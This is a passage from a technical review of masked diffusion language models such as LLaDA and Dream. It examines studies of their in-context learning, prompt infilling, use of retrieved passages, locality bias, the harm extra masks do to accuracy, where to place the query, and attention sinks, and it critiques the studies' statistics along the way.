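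List Functions is the best of the four for studying how a model infers a rule. It resembles the word-reversal example in the first section, and one demonstration often fits several rules. Movie Director is more like the tasks in Piskorz and colleagues' study, since LLaDA already scored above 94% with four demonstrations.

Accuracy was higher with 16 demonstrations than with one in all 16 combinations of model and task. Only eight of those combinations tested models that filled in masks in the usual way, LLaDA 1.5 and a model called dQwen3.5. Four others tested Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model included for comparison, and the last four tested NVIDIA's Nemotron, which in this test wrote its answers as a continuation of the prompt with causal attention.

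The diffusion models also had an advantage over Qwen3 because Xue and colleagues gave them exactly as many masks as the correct answer had tokens. This reveals the answer's length, which is especially informative when the answer is a list. The models committed one token at a time from left to right, so the experiment provides little evidence about the confidence-based order that LLaDA normally uses.

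The same study measured how much the model relies on the demonstrations, by scoring each candidate answer u twice:

$$R(u) = \log \frac{P(u \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(u \mid \text{prompt with the demonstrations' outputs masked})}$$

If R is zero, showing the model the demonstrations' outputs did not change the probability of that answer. With an ideal predictor, R averaged over correct answers would equal the mutual information between the answer and those outputs, given the rest of the prompt. R per token for the correct answers generally rose as Xue and colleagues added demonstrations.

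They then used R to choose among answers, drawing 64 samples per prompt and giving more weight to those with high R. With four demonstrations, this raised LLaDA's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on SST-2 and by 2.9 to 6.6 points on the other tasks, so ordinary sampling had left some of the information in the demonstrations unused.

The method can also favor a wrong answer, because R measures how strongly the demonstrations support a sample rather than whether it is correct. In one code-editing task, 7 of 16 samples were correct, but one wrong sample had a much higher R and received 62% of the total weight.

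### Several queries in one prompt

A masked model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so a prompt can contain several queries, each followed by its own masks, with demonstrations in between. An autoregressive model can also answer a batch of queries by listing the answers at the end, but it normally can't use the text after a gap to fill it unless the user rearranges the prompt or the model has a special infilling format.

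Xue and colleagues tested LLaDA on List Functions with up to eight queries per prompt. With 16 demonstrations, its accuracy per query barely changed, from 73.6% with one query per prompt to 72.3% with eight.

LLaDA answered all eight queries in a prompt correctly 44.5% of the time with 16 demonstrations and 24.3% with two. If the eight answers were independent, each with a 72.3% chance of being right, the figure with 16 demonstrations would be about 7%. The queries in a prompt share a rule, and some rules are easier than others, so a model that infers the rule tends to get every query right. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than the answers helping each other.

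Xue and colleagues have more direct evidence that finished answers can substitute for demonstrations. They revealed the correct answers to eight queries one at a time and measured how much the original demonstrations still helped with the next query. The benefit generally shrank as more answers became visible. The theory section described the same effect within a single answer, where the prompt adds no information about "York" once "New" is in place. However, the revealed answers were correct, and a model's own mistakes might cause errors on later queries.

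They also tested LLaDA on a practical task, updating Java code in several places after a programmer had moved some of it into a helper function. On 80 tasks, showing LLaDA one accepted edit raised the success rate by 14.7 percentage points when there was one place left to edit and by 17.5 when there were two. Another language model judged the edits, and nobody ran the code.

All these scores depend on the user knowing the length of every answer. When a trained predictor chose the lengths instead, the three diffusion models kept only 35–48% of their per-query accuracy on List Functions. On the full set of 127 Java tasks, LLaDA's success rate fell from 74.4% to 15.8%. So far, joint answering works mostly when the user can tell the model how many masks to fill.

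### Filling in the prompt from its answers

A masked model could also write the instruction for a prompt, given some worked examples and a gap where the instruction belongs. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi call this prompt infilling. The model fills the gap several times, a program tests each version on the worked examples, and the user keeps the best one for all later queries.

The public versions of LLaDA and Dream are bad at using worked examples to fill in masked parts of a prompt. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi put 128 masks at the start of a GSM8K prompt and had each model fill them using 16 worked examples. Dream's accuracy with the resulting prompts was 54.3%, compared with 81.0% when it was given a plain question. LLaDA's was 69.8% according to their table and 64.8% according to their text, both lower than its accuracy without infilling. In the example they print, LLaDA filled every mask with an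 end-of-text token.

Instruction fine-tuning is the proposed reason the model has trouble restoring a masked prompt. In pre-training, the model learns to predict questions from answers as well as answers from questions. Fine-tuning masks only the response, so the model never has to restore a prompt during this last stage of training. The end-of-text tokens in its output probably come from the padding in LLaDA's fine-tuning data, which teaches the model to fill unneeded masks with them.

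To test this, they fine-tuned the models again with masks in both the prompt and the response. In training, the models read a text and a scoring guide, then gave a score. For the test, LLaDA filled in part of a scoring prompt itself and used that prompt to grade the 2,780 problems in BigGen-Bench. The table shows the rank correlation between its scores and the reference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

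| Extra fine-tuning of LLaDA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.078 |
| Masks in the response only | 0.406 |
| Masks in prompt and response | 0.548 |
| Masks in both, then in the response only | 0.525 |

Masking the prompt clearly helped, but response-only fine-tuning, which never masks the prompt, produced the largest gain, so much of the improvement must come from practice at grading. Results on a second benchmark, SummEval, are less consistent. With a prompt template written by Claude, masking the prompt raised the correlation from 0.058 to 0.345. With the main template, the table shows response-only training ahead, 0.504 to 0.465, but the text gives the figures in the opposite order.

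On GSM8K, a prompt filled in by the retrained LLaDA led to 76.4% correct answers with about 316 tokens, compared with 73.1% for 16 demonstrations totaling 3,334 tokens. A short instruction can evidently replace many demonstrations on a task the model already knows.

Some of the infilled text is odd. In one scoring guide, LLaDA replaced descriptions such as "Poor overall" with "Score of 1.2" and "Score of 1.8". This made the grader give decimal scores, which agreed better with human ratings. The infilled text reflected a useful feature of the answer format, but not necessarily what made a text good.

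### Answering from retrieved passages

Prompts often contain reference material instead of demonstrations. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on five question-answering datasets, with and without such passages. The scores below are averages of accuracy and F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The last column is the gain from adding passages, divided by the difference between 100 and the score without them.

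| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 | 10% |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 13% |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 | 18% |
| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 | 33% |

The masked models gained more than twice as much on average. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models are much better at using retrieved evidence to answer correctly. They attribute this to how attention moves around the prompt, which a later section examines.

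The masked models started from lower scores, so they had more to gain. That can't fully explain their larger gains, since they also finished higher and gained a larger share of what was possible. Dream gained 3.6 points more than Qwen, but 1.9 of those points come from its lower start. With passages in the prompt, Dream scores only 1.7 points higher than Qwen overall, and Qwen is slightly more accurate on two of the five datasets, HotpotQA and T-REx. Dai and colleagues' claim that the masked models are more accurate on every dataset holds for LLaDA but not for Dream.

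LLaDA's result is harder to dismiss. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 84.9%, overtaking Llama's, which rose from 61.5% to 74.8%.

But LLaDA and Llama differ in much more than masking. Llama 3's much larger training set probably explains why it recalls facts better. A model that recalls more facts may also rely on them instead of the passage when the two disagree. Adding passages sometimes lowered accuracy. On T-REx, which asks for facts about named entities, Qwen's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 30.0%.

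Instruction tuning may also affect the comparison. The results table lists the models only as Llama, Qwen, Dream and Llada, without saying whether they are base or instruction-tuned versions. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 led Dream by 1.7 points on GSM8K before instruction tuning and by 10.6 points after it, though by then Qwen2.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning and Dream had not.

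Dai and colleagues also placed one useful passage among a growing number of irrelevant ones. The masked model's accuracy fell more slowly than the autoregressive model's. This result fits their explanation better than the average scores do, because it compares each model's accuracy with its own accuracy when there were fewer irrelevant passages. The test still can't separate the effect of masked training from the effects of the models' other differences. That would require training a masked and an autoregressive model on the same data, with the same fine-tuning, and giving both the same passages.

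The two masked models also differ by almost nine points with passages in the prompt. If masking were the main cause, Dream should have scored closer to LLaDA. The scores are consistent with Dream having kept some of Qwen's way of using passages through conversion, and also with LLaDA's advantage coming from its training data.

### Mercury, Gemini Diffusion and DiffusionGemma

To tell whether a model learns from demonstrations, we need its scores on the same queries with different numbers of demonstrations, preferably ones with arbitrary labels. Mercury's reported speeds and O'Donoghue's arithmetic example for Gemini Diffusion don't include this comparison, so we can't tell from them whether either model learns from demonstrations.

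Anyone with access to Mercury's interface could run such a test by changing the prompt and counting correct answers. Other experiments in this section need the weights or control over the sampler. To compute R, a researcher has to mask the demonstrations' outputs and read the probability of a given answer. Testing Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's explanation requires fine-tuning the model again. Without the weights, an outsider also can't set the number of masks or check whether an answer was already settled after the first pass, so they could learn little about how the model reached even a good few-shot score.

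DiffusionGemma has open weights, so researchers can run all of these tests on it, though some would need changes. LLaDA answered several queries at once by filling gaps in the middle of a prompt using demonstrations that came later. DiffusionGemma can't yet do this because it processes the prompt with causal attention.

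## Prompt experiments: where the examples stand and how many masks follow them

The benchmarks in the previous section varied the number of demonstrations. Other experiments keep the demonstrations the same and change the prompt's layout by moving the useful demonstrations away from the query, moving the query itself, or adding masks after it. The correct answer stays the same, so a change in accuracy must come from how the network processes its input.

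### Accuracy falls with distance from the masked answer

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLaDA and Dream use distant demonstrations about as well as nearby ones, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 for comparison. One might expect them to, because they attend in both directions and learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text. The tasks resemble the abstract ones in the group's earlier workshop paper. Each question has three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For example, if the options are "knit", "quirky" and "persuade" and the rule is to choose the adjective, the answer is B.

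Every prompt contains 50 demonstrations, but only ten follow the rule that applies to the query. The other 40 are distractors in the same format, with numbers instead of words and a different rule, such as choosing the smallest. Pairing eight word rules with two number rules gives 16 combinations, each with 1,000 test questions. The answer is always one letter, so the model needs to fill only one mask, and decoding order can't affect the result.

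The more usual test of this kind hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. Piskorz and colleagues avoided this test because LLaDA's base version already scores 100% at the lengths it was trained on. Inferring a rule from several demonstrations is harder, so it can expose weaknesses in prompts short enough for both models.

In the main experiment, the ten relevant demonstrations moved as a block through the distractors while the query stayed at the end. LLaDA and Dream were most accurate when the block came just before the query, and steadily less accurate as the block moved farther away. Autoregressive models often have a U-shaped curve instead, and are more accurate when the useful text is at either end of the prompt than when it is in between. The masked models had no comparable advantage at the beginning. This fits the common view that autoregressive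 models have that advantage because causal attention lets every later token attend to the first ones.

This result could mean that the models favor the end of the prompt or that they favor text near the mask. To find out which, Piskorz and colleagues moved the query, along with its masked answer, to the beginning or middle of the prompt. Accuracy was again highest when the relevant block was next to the query, so the models favor text near the mask, which Piskorz and colleagues call a locality bias.

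Performance still depends on which side the context is on, however. Accuracy was lowest overall when the query came before all the demonstrations. Dream also did better when the relevant block was to the left of the mask than to the right, as one would expect if it had kept some left-to-right bias from Qwen2.5.

A second dataset gave a similar result without distractors. Each demonstration was a point with three whole-number coordinates and the label "Above" or "Below", and the model had to label a new point, the query. The experimenters sorted the demonstrations by their distance from the new point, because the closest ones are the most informative. Accuracy fell when the most informative demonstrations appeared far from the query in the prompt, but it fell less in the masked models than in the autoregressive ones.

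The base version of LLaDA-MoE, a later LLaDA model that activates only part of its network for each token, is an exception. It was almost as accurate when the relevant block was far away as when it was nearby, although its overall accuracy was much lower when the query moved. The instruction-tuned version had the usual bias. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the base model may have benefited from training on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for LLaDA and 2,048 for Dream.

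Each average covers 16,000 questions, but the effective sample is smaller because all the questions in a task share one set of demonstrations and the 16 tasks use only eight word rules. The comparison between positions is still fair because the same demonstrations appear at every position. The models ran at 4-bit precision, which made no significant difference in a check on one task.

### Gradients agree only in part

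Piskorz and colleagues computed gradients to measure how strongly the network responded to a demonstration, since accuracy shows only whether the demonstration helped. The gradient for an input token measures how much the answer's score would change if that token's vector changed slightly. They mixed the ten relevant demonstrations with the 40 distractors, shuffled them 30 times and averaged the gradients by position.

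When the query was in the middle or at the beginning, the gradients were largest near it, which agrees with the accuracy results. When the query was at the end, the gradients formed a U-shaped curve in every model, so the first demonstrations had a large influence too. Yet the masked models were least accurate when the relevant block was farthest from the query. Gradients and accuracy also differed in LLaDA-MoE's base version, where the gradients were larger for text near the query but accuracy barely depended on position.

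These measurements don't have to match. A large gradient at the start of the prompt means the answer is sensitive to those tokens, but the network could be reacting to the format or the beginning of the text rather than to the rule. The gradients are also rescaled from 0 to 1 within each model and dataset, so they show the curve's shape but not its absolute height. The masked models had flatter curves than the autoregressive ones, especially in their base versions. Piskorz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that masked models could use the whole context, but their accuracy results only partly support that.

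### Extra masks lower accuracy in a single step

In ordinary use the answer region is longer than one token, and users rarely know the right length in advance. Piskorz and colleagues expected extra masks to help by making the models rely less on nearby text. They mixed the relevant and distracting demonstrations at random, added different numbers of masks after the query and ran a single denoising step. They measured accuracy only on the token predicted at the first mask, so the dependence error described in the theory section can't affect it.

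LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as the number of masks grew, by up to 23 percentage points for the base model and 27 for the instruction-tuned one. Dream's base and instruction-tuned models lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and were otherwise fairly stable. An ideal predictor's accuracy should hardly change. The number of masks indicates how much text will follow, but after 50 demonstrations with one-letter answers, the first token should still be the right letter.

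Replacing the extra masks with a row of dots tests whether any long run of identical tokens would confuse the model. The dots lowered LLaDA's score by only 3 points in the base version and 10 in the instruction-tuned one. So most of LLaDA's loss comes from the masks themselves, though repetition probably explains part of it in the instruction-tuned model. For Dream, dots and masks had similar effects.

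The comparison has a small flaw because the prompts with dots included a closing bracket right after the masked answer, which showed that the answer was one token long. In the prompts with extra masks, the model had to predict that bracket. The visible bracket probably accounts for little of the difference, since the demonstrations make the format obvious and LLaDA's accuracy with exactly two masks was close to its accuracy with the bracket visible.

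The proposed explanation is that masks distract the model from the relevant parts of the prompt. In support of this, LLaDA generally lost more accuracy when the prompt contained more distractors. Piskorz and colleagues also offer much weaker evidence from a wider set of tasks, where they compared the benefit of going from 5 to 25 demonstrations with the loss from going from 1 to 200 extra masks. They describe a strong correlation in the main text, but the coefficients in the appendix are −0.15 and −0.16, which means the correlation explains between 2 and 3% of the variation between tasks.

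The gradients again give a mixed picture. The table shows the average rescaled gradient per token with 50 extra masks.

| Model | Extra masks | Last 50 ordinary tokens | All ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LLaDA instruct | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Dream base | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Dream instruct | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

In all four models, each mask influences the answer far more than an ordinary token does. But this influence is largest in the base version of Dream, which loses only 6 points, so strong sensitivity to masks is not enough to cause a large loss. Dream may respond to the masks in a way that rarely changes which letter scores highest.

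The extra masks did change the locality bias. As the experimenters added more masks to the first test, LLaDA's accuracy became more even across positions, mainly because it fell at every position. A flat accuracy curve can therefore mean that a model uses the whole prompt equally well or equally badly.

Piskorz and colleagues used two other datasets to test whether the effect is specific to these puzzles. For GSM8K, they gave the model most of a worked solution and asked for only the final number, again in one step. Accuracy depended on the number of masks, but the instruction-tuned models did worst at around 25 to 30 masks instead of declining steadily. The decline was clearer for the longest tenth of the questions. On HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, LLaDA's base version lost accuracy sharply when the added masks came to about 5% of the input length. The instruction-tuned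 version was more robust.

For the base model, the cause may be unfamiliar input, since random masking in pre-training almost never leaves a long clean prompt followed by a solid block of masks. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA's instruction tuning masks only the response and therefore uses exactly this layout. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models may have learned to treat the number of masks as a hint about the answer's length. A few dozen masks would then fit neither a short answer nor a full chain of reasoning. Piskorz and colleagues call this explanation speculative because the lengths of LLaDA's training responses are not public.

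### Recovery over many steps

LLaDA normally generates over many steps, and when Piskorz and colleagues ran 40 steps instead of one, it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Committing the most confident predictions first worked better than committing positions at random, especially with many masks.

The first of the 40 steps has the same input as the one-step test, so the network makes the same prediction for the answer. If the sampler committed the answer at that step, the result would be no better. The improvement must come from runs in which the sampler fills other positions first and the network then predicts the answer again with fewer masks in the input. The wrong guess "jar" disappeared in the same way in the word-reversal example.

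Each committed token removes a mask but also adds information, so this experiment doesn't prove that removing masks causes the improvement. For example, a closing bracket in the second position confirms that the answer is one letter. Filling the same positions with neutral tokens would separate the two effects, and the dots come close to this. LLaDA lost little accuracy with dots after the answer, so having fewer masks probably matters a good deal.

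Tests of ordinary generation also suggest that a long answer region does little harm when generation takes many steps. *Beyond Fixed* (2025) ran the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA on GSM8K, using the official generation code and answer regions of different sizes. The last column is the average answer length, excluding the padding at the end.

| Masks at the start | Accuracy | Tokens in the answer |
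|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48.0% | 62 |
| 128 | 67.9% | 124 |
| 256 | 77.6% | 234 |
| 512 | 83.3% | 287 |
| 1,024 | 83.8% | 284 |
| 2,048 | 82.6% | 294 |

Short regions lower accuracy because they leave no room for the reasoning. Once the region is long enough, extending it from 512 to 2,048 masks changes accuracy by less than a point. *Streaming-dLLM* (2026) reports similarly small changes for LLaDA with five demonstrations, which scored 77.5%, 77.6% and 76.8% at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 masks. The paper's method, which removes many of the trailing masks, scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher, but it also changes how the sampler commits tokens, so the gain may not come from removing masks.

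The trailing masks may also help the model decode. *DPad* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) describes them as a scratchpad. In one layer, the masks collect information from the prompt and the text written so far, and in the next layer, the positions being decoded can read it. This idea is based on attention maps, not on a test of what the masks store. In the last layer of LLaDA 1.5, attention to these masks was also one to two orders of magnitude weaker than attention to earlier text, and it fell quickly with distance.

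Chen and colleagues removed most of the distant masks and accuracy stayed about the same, so in multi-step decoding the distant masks seem to be neither very useful nor very harmful. This is compatible with the one-step results, where the masks next to the answer were still there when the network made its only prediction. Users who decode over hundreds of steps can mostly ignore the effect of the masks, but for those who want a long answer in a few steps, it adds to the errors from choosing several tokens at once.

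### Training a model to ignore extra masks

If the masks distract LLaDA, then teaching it to ignore them should restore its accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned it with what they call a mask-agnostic loss. For each training example, the program masks part of the answer and makes two copies of the result, z₁ and z₂, which differ only in the number of masks added at the end. The loss has two parts:

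$$\mathrm{loss} = \frac{\alpha}{2pn}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z_k)\;+\;\frac{\beta p}{n}\sum_{i\in H}\mathrm{TV}\big(p_\theta(x_i\mid z_1),\,p_\theta(x_i\mid z_2)\big)$$

H is the set of n masked answer positions, and p is the masking probability, called t in the first section. The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalises any difference between the two predicted distributions at each position. TV is the total variation distance, which their code computes by adding up the absolute differences in probability. If the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with few masks but 0.5 each with many, the penalty before weighting is 0.4. The constants α and β set the balance between the two parts.

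The factor p in the second part gives consistency the most weight when nearly all of the answer is masked. The model then has few answer tokens to guide it, so extra masks can do the most harm.

About 1,200 training steps on general instruction data, with no examples of the test tasks, made LLaDA's single-step predictions much more robust to added masks. Its scores on filling heavily masked text hardly changed. A control model trained with only the first part of the loss also saw different numbers of masks, but it did not become robust in the same way. Varying the number of masks in training was therefore not enough, at least over such a short run. The control used different learning rates, but the difference went in opposite directions for the base and instruction-tuned models, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

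The fix is only partial. With two to six decoding steps, the gap between LLaDA's best and worst accuracy, as a percentage of the best, shrank from 15.5% to 7.9% for the base model and from 27.5% to 17.0% for the instruction-tuned model. On the GSM8K test, the general fine-tuning evened out the scores but lowered them. Training on GSM8K itself made LLaDA insensitive to the number of masks and raised its accuracy.

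These results show that LLaDA's architecture doesn't force it to be distracted by the masks, since the same network can learn to ignore them. Piskorz and colleagues call the effect a training artifact. That seems right, but we can't tell from a successful fix which part of the original training caused the effect. It could be the masking pattern, the padding of short responses or something else.

The fine-tuning also weakened the locality bias, although the loss has no term for the position of demonstrations. LLaDA's base version became more accurate when the relevant block was far from the query. The instruction-tuned version became about equally accurate at every position, but its overall accuracy dropped slightly. The proposed explanation is that a model that attends less to masks can attend more to the prompt. This fits the results, but they don't include a measurement of how the fine-tuned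 model distributes its attention.

### Does the loss weighting cause the locality bias?

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the factor 1/p in the standard loss. This factor gives the most weight to tokens in lightly masked text, where the neighbouring words are usually visible and often enough to predict the missing token. A model trained this way might learn to rely on nearby words and make too little use of the rest of the context. They leave the study of the mechanism to future work.

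The weight applies to each masked token, and lightly masked text has few of them, so the argument is weaker than it seems. In *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the loss as a sum over the number of visible tokens, with one term for each number from zero to all but one. Every amount of context counts equally, as it does in autoregressive training.

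With the factor 1/p, the word immediately to the left of a masked token is visible half the time, averaged over masked tokens in training and weighted by their share of the loss. Without the factor, heavily masked text would dominate, and the word would be visible only a third of the time. In autoregressive training, the previous word is visible for every token after the first. So the weighting increases the model's exposure to nearby context, but masked training still provides less of it than autoregressive training. This may be why the bias is often weaker in masked models, but it also means that the factor can't be a special cause of locality.

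Other evidence also counts against the factor as the main cause:

- Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 favor nearby demonstrations too, and their loss has no such factor.
- LLaDA-MoE's base version learned from scratch with the masked diffusion loss but had almost no locality bias in its accuracy.
- The mask-agnostic loss keeps the factor in its first part, and yet it reduced the bias.

The weighting also can't change an ideal model's predictions (see the theory section), and Hong and colleagues prove the same for any mix of masking levels. It can therefore only affect networks that fall short of the ideal. Real networks do, so this narrows the hypothesis without ruling it out.

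A simpler explanation is that nearby words are usually the most informative in ordinary language. Hong and colleagues measured how this affects training in a model of about 100 million parameters, using texts of 128 tokens. They masked one central token and computed the gradient that would update the network, then masked eight more tokens within a given distance and computed it again. When the eight were the nearest neighbours, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.11 (1 would mean the same direction). When the eight could be anywhere within 128 tokens, it was 0.94. Most of what the network learns from a masked word thus depends on the few words around it.

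They also tried two ways of emphasising half-masked text. Training the network on such text more often let it reach the same validation loss up to about four times faster. Keeping the usual mix but giving half-masked text a larger weight in the loss did not speed up training. So which maskings the network is trained on seems to matter more than how the loss weights them. But the experiment measured learning speed rather than the use of distant text, so it is only indirect evidence about locality.

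*Lost in the Middle* (2025), which studied other language models, also traces position effects to what the training data requires a model to remember. Training on tasks that mostly need recent information produces a preference for the end of the text, while training on tasks that need much earlier information produces a preference for the beginning. The paper found that reading in both directions weakens position effects in models with a separate encoder. If the training-data explanation applies to LLaDA, it prefers nearby text because its training texts reward that preference. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical masked models with different weightings and repeating the moving-block test.

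### Putting the query before the demonstrations

Autoregressive models need the query at the end of the prompt, but masked models can take it anywhere. *Where to Place the Query?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared query positions using the base versions of LLaDA and Dream. Each prompt had four relevant demonstrations in a fixed order, so the query could go in five places. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the query came last and when it came first.

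| Task | LLaDA, last | LLaDA, first | Dream, last | Dream, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.8 | 61.4 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| MATH | 23.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| MBPP | 48.8 | 41.0 | 65.2 | 46.3 |
| Sudoku | 79.0 | 83.0 | 30.0 | 86.4 |
| Countdown | 31.0 | 32.0 | 48.1 | 34.7 |

Both models do better on school math, competition math and short programs when the query comes last. This agrees with the finding that LLaDA and Dream did worst with the query at the beginning. On Sudoku, however, both models did better with the query first. Li and colleagues think the best position depends on the task, because a math solution has to develop from left to right, while a Sudoku grid has to satisfy many constraints at once. Moving the query also changes the order in which the model writes its answer, which a later section covers.

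Dream's 56-point gain on Sudoku should be treated with caution because its score of 30.0 with the query last is surprisingly low. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Dream scored 81.0 with eight demonstrations and the usual prompt format. The particular query-last prompt used here may have caused some other problem for Dream. LLaDA's gain is a more ordinary four points.

Li and colleagues' main claim is that the position of the query matters about as much as the choice of demonstrations. To measure this, they tested several sets of demonstrations with the query at every position. The position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across positions, averaged over the sets. The example spread is the standard deviation across sets, averaged over positions. The ratio r is the example spread divided by the position spread, so a value below 1 means position matters more.

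| Task | Position spread (points) | Example spread (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 2.35 | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| Sudoku | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| MBPP | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| MATH | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

These spreads are so small that chance could account for much of them. Li and colleagues don't report the number of test questions or sets of demonstrations behind the table, but they mention 200 GSM8K questions for a different analysis. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points with 200 questions and 1.3 points with all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. Using the same questions at every position cancels only some of this noise. If chance made up most of both spreads, r would be close to 1 whether or not position mattered.

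The spreads also don't fit the accuracy table. For LLaDA on GSM8K, accuracy at the first and last of the five positions differs by 9.4 points, so the standard deviation across positions must be at least 3 points, but the reported spread is 1.16. For Dream on Sudoku, the minimum is almost 18 points, but the reported spread is 1.72. The two tables may come from different runs or models. In any case, the ratios are poor evidence that position and examples matter equally, and the accuracy table is the better guide. If its gaps are real, position matters considerably more than the spreads suggest.

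Li and colleagues also averaged the attention from the query's tokens to each demonstration in Sudoku prompts, over all layers and denoising steps. Attention was strongest for the demonstrations next to the query. This pattern resembles the locality bias, and it held as they moved the query through the prompt.

But nearness to demonstrations can't explain which position works best. When the query's position was random, LLaDA scored 63.1% on Sudoku, well below its scores with the query first or last. If each of the five positions was equally likely, it averaged only about 51% in the three middle ones, even though a query there has a demonstration on each side and a query at either end has only one neighbour. Strong attention to a demonstration evidently doesn't guarantee that the demonstration helps.

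The best position also varied with the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, GSM8K accuracy was highest when the query came after the third, although the differences between positions may be small with that many. Li and colleagues therefore propose running the model with the query in every position and choosing the run with the highest average confidence over all steps. This raised LLaDA's Countdown score to 42.2% and its Sudoku score to 84.4%. On MBPP it did worse than leaving the query at the end, by 2.6 points for LLaDA and 7.9 for Dream, so confidence does not reliably identify a good position.

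### Why retrieved passages give a different picture

Dai and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about masked models. Besides the test with irrelevant passages described in the previous section, they varied the position of the one useful passage among the others. The accuracy of the autoregressive models followed the familiar U-shaped curve, while that of the masked models varied much less. In another test, the answer required facts from several passages, and they changed how those passages were spread through the prompt without changing their content. The masked model was again more accurate on average and less affected by the layout.

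The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Dai and colleagues call the masked models robust because they vary less than autoregressive ones, while Piskorz and colleagues call them biased because their accuracy depends on position at all. Both can be true, and in the test with labelled points, the masked models were biased, but less than the autoregressive models.

The tasks also differ in how the model can find and use relevant context. A useful passage usually shares names and other words with the question, so an attention head can find it anywhere in the prompt by matching them. A demonstration of choosing the adjective shares almost nothing with the next question except its format, which the distractors share too, so the model has to work out which demonstrations are relevant and combine several of them. LLaDA's perfect score on finding a single planted sentence fits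 this explanation and suggests that distance matters little when the model only has to locate something. The test with scattered facts is harder because the model also has to combine information, but it can still search for words that each fact may share with the question or another fact.

Context length is a less convincing explanation for why the two studies differ. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that position effects in language models depend on how much of the context window the input fills. The weakness in the middle is consistent up to about half of the window, and beyond that a preference for the end takes over. By a rough count, 50 short demonstrations take up a little over a thousand tokens, which is more than half of Dream's 2,048 but well under half of LLaDA's 4,096, yet both models had the bias. LLaDA-MoE's base version, which has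 a longer window, showed almost no bias, which suggests that length plays some part. But ten retrieved passages are unlikely to be much shorter than 50 one-line demonstrations, so length probably doesn't explain the difference.

The number of masks could in principle matter more, since extra masks even out LLaDA's accuracy across positions, and Dai and colleagues don't state how many masks or denoising steps they used. However, extra masks do this by lowering accuracy at every position, and LLaDA was the most accurate of their four models when it had passages to read. Its stable accuracy with passages is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of too many masks.

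## Attention measurements: where the model looks as denoising proceeds

The masked models' accuracy stays steady with retrieved passages, which Dai and colleagues attribute to how attention moves around the prompt. Anyone with a model's weights can record its attention at every denoising step, but it is harder to tell whether a change in attention affects the answer.

### Attention received and attention sinks

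The weight a_ij gives how much position i reads from position j. For a sequence of S tokens, the attention r that token j receives at step t, in head h of layer l, is the average of that head's weights at that step over all reading positions:

$$r_j = \frac{a_{1j} + a_{2j} + \dots + a_{Sj}}{S}$$

The attention weights leaving each position add up to 1, so in the word-reversal example, which has 29 positions, the average token receives about 3.4% of the attention.

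An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than average, often without carrying relevant content. Xiao and colleagues, who first described sinks in language models, traced them to the requirement that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the head must still assign that total. In autoregressive models, the attention then usually goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to.

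Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, count a token as a sink if

$$r_j > \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k + \varepsilon$$

They set ε to 3, which excluded at least 96% of the tokens in a sequence of 64. As printed, the formula would exclude every token, because r can't be larger than 1. The threshold makes sense if their program added up the weights without dividing by S. A sink in the 29-position example would then need to receive about 13% of all attention, or four times the average.

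### Sinks that move between steps

Rulli and colleagues examined the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a multimodal model built from LLaDA. All three have attention sinks, and in LLaDA and Dream many of them move or vanish during generation.

An attention sink in LLaDA often stays in place for several steps, but one that appeared at step 96 was gone at step 97. Rulli and colleagues report that LLaDA's sinks form on punctuation, white space and end-of-sequence tokens. Deeper layers have fewer sinks, down to one or two per layer. In some heads in the deepest layers, masked positions attend to one sink and visible positions to another.

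In Dream, a sink often starts at the rightmost mask and moves left as the sampler fills in tokens, whatever those tokens are. This is clearest in the early layers. Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream relies on position because it began as an autoregressive model. Masked diffusion doesn't always produce moving sinks. MMaDA's mostly stay in place, and many of its layers have no clear sinks.

The table shows each token's share of all sinks found. Dai and colleagues define sinks in nearly the same way but call them "floating tokens".

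| Token | LLaDA (Rulli and colleagues) | Dream (Rulli and colleagues) | Masked models (Dai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 36.8% | 9.0% | 61.1% |
| Mask | 36.6% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
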